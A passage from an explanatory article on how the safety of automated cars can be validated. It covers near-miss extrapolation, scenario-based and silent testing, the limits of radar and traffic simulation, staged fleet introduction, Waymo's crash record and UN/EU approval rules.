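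Junietz judged the uncertainty from the chosen parameters to be about as large as the statistical uncertainty. More driving reduces the statistical uncertainty, and he thought that more recordings of human drivers might also rule out some parameter choices. The index also doesn't measure how severe an accident would be, but the required test distance becomes impractical only when the proof has to cover injuries and deaths.

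I think the most serious difficulty is that nobody can check the method for new automated cars, where it would be most useful. For human drivers, engineers can compare the estimate with accident statistics and adjust the parameters. New automated cars have no such statistics, and a car that reacts faster than a human needs different parameters. Junietz hoped to take some of these parameters, such as the time the car needs to process data and act, from the car's design.

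### Situations that no recording contains

Extrapolation also fails for accidents that have no near misses. Junietz gives the example of an object on the road that the car's sensors cannot detect. The car hits it every time, so there are no near misses from which to estimate the danger.

Scenario-based testing has a similar limit. Junietz considered it suitable for comparing automated systems with each other or with human drivers, but not necessarily for showing how safe a system is overall. A test places the car in a situation that a capable driver might have seen coming and avoided, so it does not show how often the car would get into that situation on its own. Developers also probably know the scenarios in advance, whereas real traffic can produce situations they did not expect. The confidence justified by passing every test depends on how much of real driving the tests cover.

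Nobody can list all the missing situations. Some have never occurred near a recording vehicle, and others will arise only once automated cars change how people drive. Junietz reports that Winner and colleagues called this the dark matter problem in *Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving* (2018). They proposed measuring it indirectly, by having engineers drive in real traffic, possibly with silent testing, and count the situations that surprise them. The engineers add each surprise to the test catalogue so that it isn't counted again. If surprises become steadily rarer, engineers can extrapolate the trend to estimate how many remain.

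The safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that the trend may be misleading. Suppose a car faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 km, so that it meets one surprise every 10,000 km on average. After a million kilometres, engineers will almost certainly have seen all ten kinds, and once they fix them, the surprises stop. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion kilometres. The average rate is the same, but after a million kilometres engineers have seen only about 100 kinds. Fixing all of them lowers the rate by just 0.1%.

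Real traffic may well contain both common and very rare surprises. The common ones would then disappear first, so the surprise rate would fall and then flatten out once only the very rare ones were left. Engineers who extrapolated from the early decline would underestimate the remaining danger. The surprise rate is still worth measuring, because continued driving would eventually reveal the flattening, but engineers cannot use it to predict where the curve will level off. Anyone who relies on the trend therefore needs evidence that there are not many very rare surprises, although Koopman's objection does not prove that there are.

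### Other ways to shorten the test drive

Winner's former institute returned to the problem in a study with the supplier Continental, which funded it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods for reducing the test driving needed to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They found none that was free of gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none that could fully replace field tests. They stress that their ratings are subjective. For six of the methods, they identified specific research that is still needed:

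| Method | How it would save driving | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme value theory | Estimates rare failures from more frequent near-failures | Rules for choosing the metric and applying the theory |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces road driving with selected situations | Accepted measures of coverage, and thresholds for how much is enough |
| Splitting a failure into stages | Measures how often a trigger occurs and how often it leads to failure | Valid probabilities where these depend on the particular system |
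| Bayesian statistics | Counts experience with earlier systems as evidence | A reliable way to turn that experience into numbers |
| Demanding routes | Concentrates driving where failures are more likely | A way to convert the results back to ordinary driving |
| Reusing old recordings | Replays earlier drives to a new system | Proof that the recordings remain valid for new sensors |

Betschinske and colleagues called extreme value theory very promising. They considered research on it particularly important because engineers can also learn from near-failures how a system behaves internally. But they confirmed that the estimates depend strongly on the choice of metric, a problem Junietz had encountered six years earlier.

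Betschinske and colleagues were more doubtful that scenario-based testing could replace distance-based testing. They found no specific coverage thresholds in the literature, and judged that the method had not yet been shown to reduce overall test effort in practice. They expected some field testing to remain necessary even if these problems are solved, because engineers need data from real traffic to check whether their scenarios cover it.

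## Whether simulations can be trusted, and what vehicles on the road add

How far engineers can trust a simulated test depends on which parts of it they simulate. Wachenfeld's grid classifies tests by whether the vehicle and its surroundings are each real, artificial or virtual, and it includes several mixed arrangements between a drive on public roads and a pure computer simulation.

| Test | Vehicle | Surroundings | Gain | Loss |
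| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public road | Real | Real | Includes influences nobody thought of | Situations come by chance, and other people are at risk |
| Test track | Real | Staged with dummies and instructed drivers | Dangerous situations are repeatable | Little variety, and nobody behaves unexpectedly |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real car on an empty surface | Virtual traffic | Real tyres and brakes, harmless collisions | Real sensor signals from traffic |
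| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real control unit, virtual car | Virtual | Real computing hardware and timing | Real vehicle motion and sensing |
| Software simulation | Virtual | Virtual | Many tests at once, before a prototype exists | Everything the models leave out |

Wachenfeld and Winner could point to one case in which authorities already accepted simulated tests. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Under UN rules, a manufacturer performs a prescribed steering manoeuvre with a real car. One second after the steering ends, the car must be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate. For variants of the same model with a different length or weight, the manufacturer can submit simulations instead, provided the simulation also reproduces the real test.

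That works because the question is narrow. The variants differ in properties that engineers can measure, and the equations linking these to skidding are well known. The surface is empty, and the system only has to sense its own car's motion. An automated car's behaviour, however, also depends on how it interprets its sensor data about the surroundings and on how other people respond to it. Wachenfeld and Winner therefore held that real driving is still needed, because only comparison with real tests can show whether the models are valid.

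### Why radar is hard to simulate

A car's radar sends out radio waves and calculates an object's distance from the delay of the echo. Most of these sensors work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. A vehicle ahead reflects the waves from many points, such as the number plate and the edges of the bumper, and the echoes add up at the antenna. If one of these points moves 1 mm further away relative to another, its signal travels 2 mm further there and back. That is about half a wavelength, so two echoes that reinforced each other now cancel out.

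The signal can therefore vary widely even when a driver would notice no change. To reproduce it at every instant, a simulator would need the other vehicle's shape and movement to within a fraction of a millimetre. In practice, engineers can only hope to reproduce how the signal fluctuates on average.

Radar waves also bounce off other objects along the way. A guardrail can act as a mirror and make a car appear where there is none. Waves that pass underneath a van can usefully reveal a vehicle hidden in front of it. A model that includes only straight lines of sight reproduces neither effect. Radar also has limited resolution. If a sensor can separate only directions at least 2 degrees apart, it cannot distinguish two vehicles travelling at the same speed 3.5 m apart at a distance of 100 m. It may then miss a motorcycle beside a lorry because their echoes merge.

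The simplest simulators give the planning software a perfect list of the surrounding objects. This is fast, but it does not test perception. A more realistic simulator removes or shifts objects at random, as often as the real sensor gets them wrong. The test can still be too easy if the errors are independent from one moment to the next. A false object mirrored in a guardrail can persist as long as the guardrail does, and a car that ignores a false object for a tenth of a second may brake hard for one that stays for two seconds. The most detailed simulators trace the sensor's waves through a three-dimensional scene. This takes much more computing time per test case, and there are already too many cases to run.

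### Running the same test twice

Researchers can measure the difference between simulation and reality by running the same test in both. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes such a comparison, using a small-scale car on a closed track and a digital copy of it in a simulator. The driving software had learned to keep its lane by imitating a human driver. The simulated results also held on the track under some test conditions, where a physical test would have been unnecessary, but not under others, even though the digital copy was faithful. Lane keeping with a small-scale car is a fairly easy case, so simulations of full-size cars in traffic are unlikely to match reality more closely without more elaborate models.

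The track also had no other drivers, who are about as hard to model as the sensors. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) shows how much they matter. It took recorded scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, and continued each scene with two models of the surrounding traffic. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The formula does not account for vehicles in the next lane, so its cars do not react when the tested car tries to change lanes. The other model, SMART, was trained on real traffic. Its cars reacted across lanes and started manoeuvres of their own.

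Nearly all the planners scored worse overall among the SMART cars, although many did better in lane changes and turns. A planner's score therefore depends on the simulated drivers around it. Because both versions were simulations, the comparison cannot show which result would hold on a real road.

The most optimistic answer comes from Wagner's dissertation, *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, which BMW funded and the Technical University of Munich accepted in 2021. Wagner wrote that his method proves scenario-based testing can escape the approval trap. He acknowledged that the industry had not used virtual tests for safety because of doubts about their validity, and tried to remove these doubts by tying each simulation to a real drive.

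A prototype car drives a scenario on a proving ground and records it. Software converts the recording into a description of the road and everyone's movements, and the simulator runs the scenario again. Engineers compare the two runs, including how quickly the car reacted. If the runs match, a program varies the scenario to get many more tests from one real drive. Wagner produced 500 variations of a difficult scenario, using typical manoeuvres from highD, the drone recordings that Junietz had also used.

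Wagner called the comparison "local cross-verification", and the argument depends on how much a scenario can differ from a real drive before the simulation becomes unreliable. A simulation that matches a real drive at 100 km/h with a gap of 30 m is probably still right at 105 km/h and 28 m. The match is little evidence that it is right in heavy rain, or when the gap is so small that the radar loses the vehicle ahead. Engineers therefore need enough real drives, spread over the relevant conditions, and a way to tell when a variation differs too much from the nearest one. Wagner developed a measure of the distance between scenarios that could help them tell. He also described how to add a model of the car's perception to the simulation, without which the replay mainly tests the planning. He conceded that challenges remained, and his demonstration is better evidence that the procedure can work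 than that a manufacturer could use it to release a car.

A small number of real drives cannot show that a simulator will detect rare failures. Suppose engineers repeat 100 independently chosen simulated tests in reality, and the car passes or fails as predicted every time. By the same Poisson calculation as for accidents, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of cases, at 95% confidence. If the real car would fail one test in 10,000, a million simulated tests should contain 100 failures, but a simulator that is wrong in 3% of cases could miss all of them. Engineers can reduce this problem by repeating mainly the tests in which they expect failures, though this requires knowing which tests are likely to fail.

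### Testing software that has no control

Silent testing replaces most of the simulated surroundings with real traffic. The software being tested receives real sensor signals but cannot steer or brake, while a human or an earlier automated system drives. Wachenfeld and Winner proposed the method in 2015 under the name Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. Wang (2021) developed it further in a dissertation under Winner, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, and tried it in simulation and on real roads.

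According to *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a review of ways to find test scenarios for city traffic, the original proposal has four modules. One compares the real car's path with the path the software would have taken. Another corrects the surroundings for the virtual car, a third assesses the situation, and the last saves the scenario if it is worth keeping.

The correction is necessary because the two cars drift apart. If the software brakes at 2 m/s² while the human holds a constant speed, the virtual car is 1 m behind the real one after one second, 9 m after three seconds and 25 m after five. The sensors measure every distance from the real car, so Wang used a coordinate transformation to convert the measurements to the virtual car's position. He also gave each virtual car a limited lifetime, after which a new one takes over, and used a measure of criticality to decide which scenarios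 to save. A ring buffer, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest data, keeps the data from just before the trigger.

This exposes the software to real glare, worn road markings and strange vehicles without endangering anyone. Engineers can see when it overlooks an object or would brake for no reason. Running such tests in many cars during ordinary trips could help engineers count surprising situations faster. Wang, Storms, Winner and colleagues (2024) returned to this search for unknown dangers in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, arguing that it is difficult for existing test methods to be valid, safe and fast at the same time.

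However, other road users never react to the software's decisions. Suppose a car follows 20 m behind the real car at the same speed. In the example above, it would run into the braking virtual car after about 4.5 seconds. This is a false alarm, because its driver would have braked if the car ahead had really slowed down. A missed hazard is more dangerous. If the human brakes early and the driver behind leaves more room, the virtual car also gets that room, even though the software did not brake early.

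A short lifetime keeps the virtual car close to the real one and limits both errors, but it also hides dangers that take longer to develop. Silent testing is therefore best at finding perception errors and bad decisions whose effects appear within a few seconds. It cannot show how well the automation negotiates a merge, because other road users do not react to the virtual car. *A Needle in a Haystack* states that a reliable safety assessment has to close the loop, so that the surroundings respond to the car.

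### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

Wachenfeld's strategy introduces automated cars before their safety is proved, so it limits how far they may drive. Engineers first calculate the lowest level of safety consistent with the distance driven and the accidents so far. The total distance allowed for all the automated cars is then set so that, even at this level of safety, they would probably have fewer accidents per year than society tolerates.

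Junietz assumed that such an introduction would begin after 10 million test kilometres without a fatal accident, but he did not derive this figure. At 95% confidence, that distance would show only that fatal accidents are on average more than 3.3 million km apart. Human drivers on German motorways average about 662 million km between fatal accidents.

A simplified calculation shows how the limit could grow from there. If society tolerates 39 fatal accidents a year, the fleet may drive 39 × 3.3 million km, or about 130 million km, in the first year, enough for roughly 9,000 cars at 14,000 km each. If no fatal accident happens, the record grows to 140 million km, the worst case improves to one fatal accident per 47 million km, and the limit for the second year rises to 1.8 billion km. With one fatal accident, the limit would still rise to about 1.15 billion km. Wachenfeld's own formulas also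 allow for chance fluctuations in the number of accidents.

He simulated 108 combinations of assumptions for German motorways. When 39 fatal accidents were tolerated, a car 1.34 times as safe as human drivers was proved safer in the fourth year, and a car ten times as safe after about seven months. Two cars that were much less safe than human drivers were identified within half a year. Longer testing before customers began driving the cars hardly changed when the proof was reached, because customers drove most of the necessary distance.

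The number of tolerated accidents mattered much more. When Wachenfeld lowered it from 39 to 3, the proof for the slightly safer car was not complete within 30 years. With zero tolerated accidents, fewer than 2,000 cars were on the road after 30 years. A society that refuses any additional risk would therefore never find out whether the technology is safer.

The figure of 39 describes how much the yearly number of fatal accidents on German motorways varies around its long-term trend. An increase of this size would be hard to notice in the statistics, which makes it a convenient limit but an odd justification for tolerating deaths. Junietz used more recent years and a different trend curve, and arrived at about 23. He also distinguished between users, who benefit from the cars, bystanders, who only share the road with them, and society as a whole. While automated cars are rare, bystanders seldom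 meet one, so the users' requirements are the strictest. From a market share of about 10%, the requirements of bystanders and society become the strictest.

Under Junietz's assumptions, a car that only just satisfied its users would become unacceptable to society after about four years. If updates made the car 10% safer each year, it would remain acceptable. But the permitted distance is based on the record of earlier versions. The strategy therefore needs a rule for how much of that record still counts after an update, or a manufacturer that improves its car would have to go back to a small fleet.

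### What robotaxis have shown

Robotaxi companies have followed a similar path, starting with small fleets in a few cities and then expanding, but without an agreed limit on accidents. Waymo has published the most detailed safety record. By January 2025, its cars had driven 56.7 million miles (91 million km) with nobody at the wheel, nine times the distance that Junietz assumed for the start.

In a peer-reviewed 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared this record with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, and their result depends on how well they matched the human figures to the streets where the robotaxis drive. But a difference this large is hard to explain by the choice of comparison alone, and a test fleet could never have measured such injuries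 before the launch.

At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record without any deaths would prove nothing. By September 2025, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, in which one would expect 1.4 deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If this death counts, the statistical test requires 4.7 reference distances instead of three, or about 435 million miles. It would be reasonable to exclude the death because the robotaxi was not to blame, but then the human figure must also exclude deaths for which the human driver being assessed was not to blame.

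The national average is also a poor standard for city streets, since it includes fast rural roads. Robotaxi records are even less useful for assessing a car meant to drive at 130 km/h on German motorways, where there are fewer pedestrians but collisions are more violent.

### What approval rules require

European and UN rules have adopted much of the scenario-based method but do not accept simulation as the only evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. An amendment raised its original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, especially for situations that are difficult to stage. They have to show that the simulator is valid for the scenario in question, and how well its results agree with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the prescribed track tests.

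EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles. It sets out traffic scenarios that manufacturers must consider, and authorities combine an audit of the safety concept with tests on tracks and public roads. A separate part on the credibility of simulations requires manufacturers to document their models, state where these are valid and compare them with real tests. Manufacturers must also report on safety after the vehicles enter service, so the evidence continues to grow after approval, as Wachenfeld wanted.

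The regulation mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target but does not prescribe a test distance. At an average of 60 km/h, that is one death per 600 million km, close to the motorway figure from which Wachenfeld calculated his 6.62 billion test kilometres.
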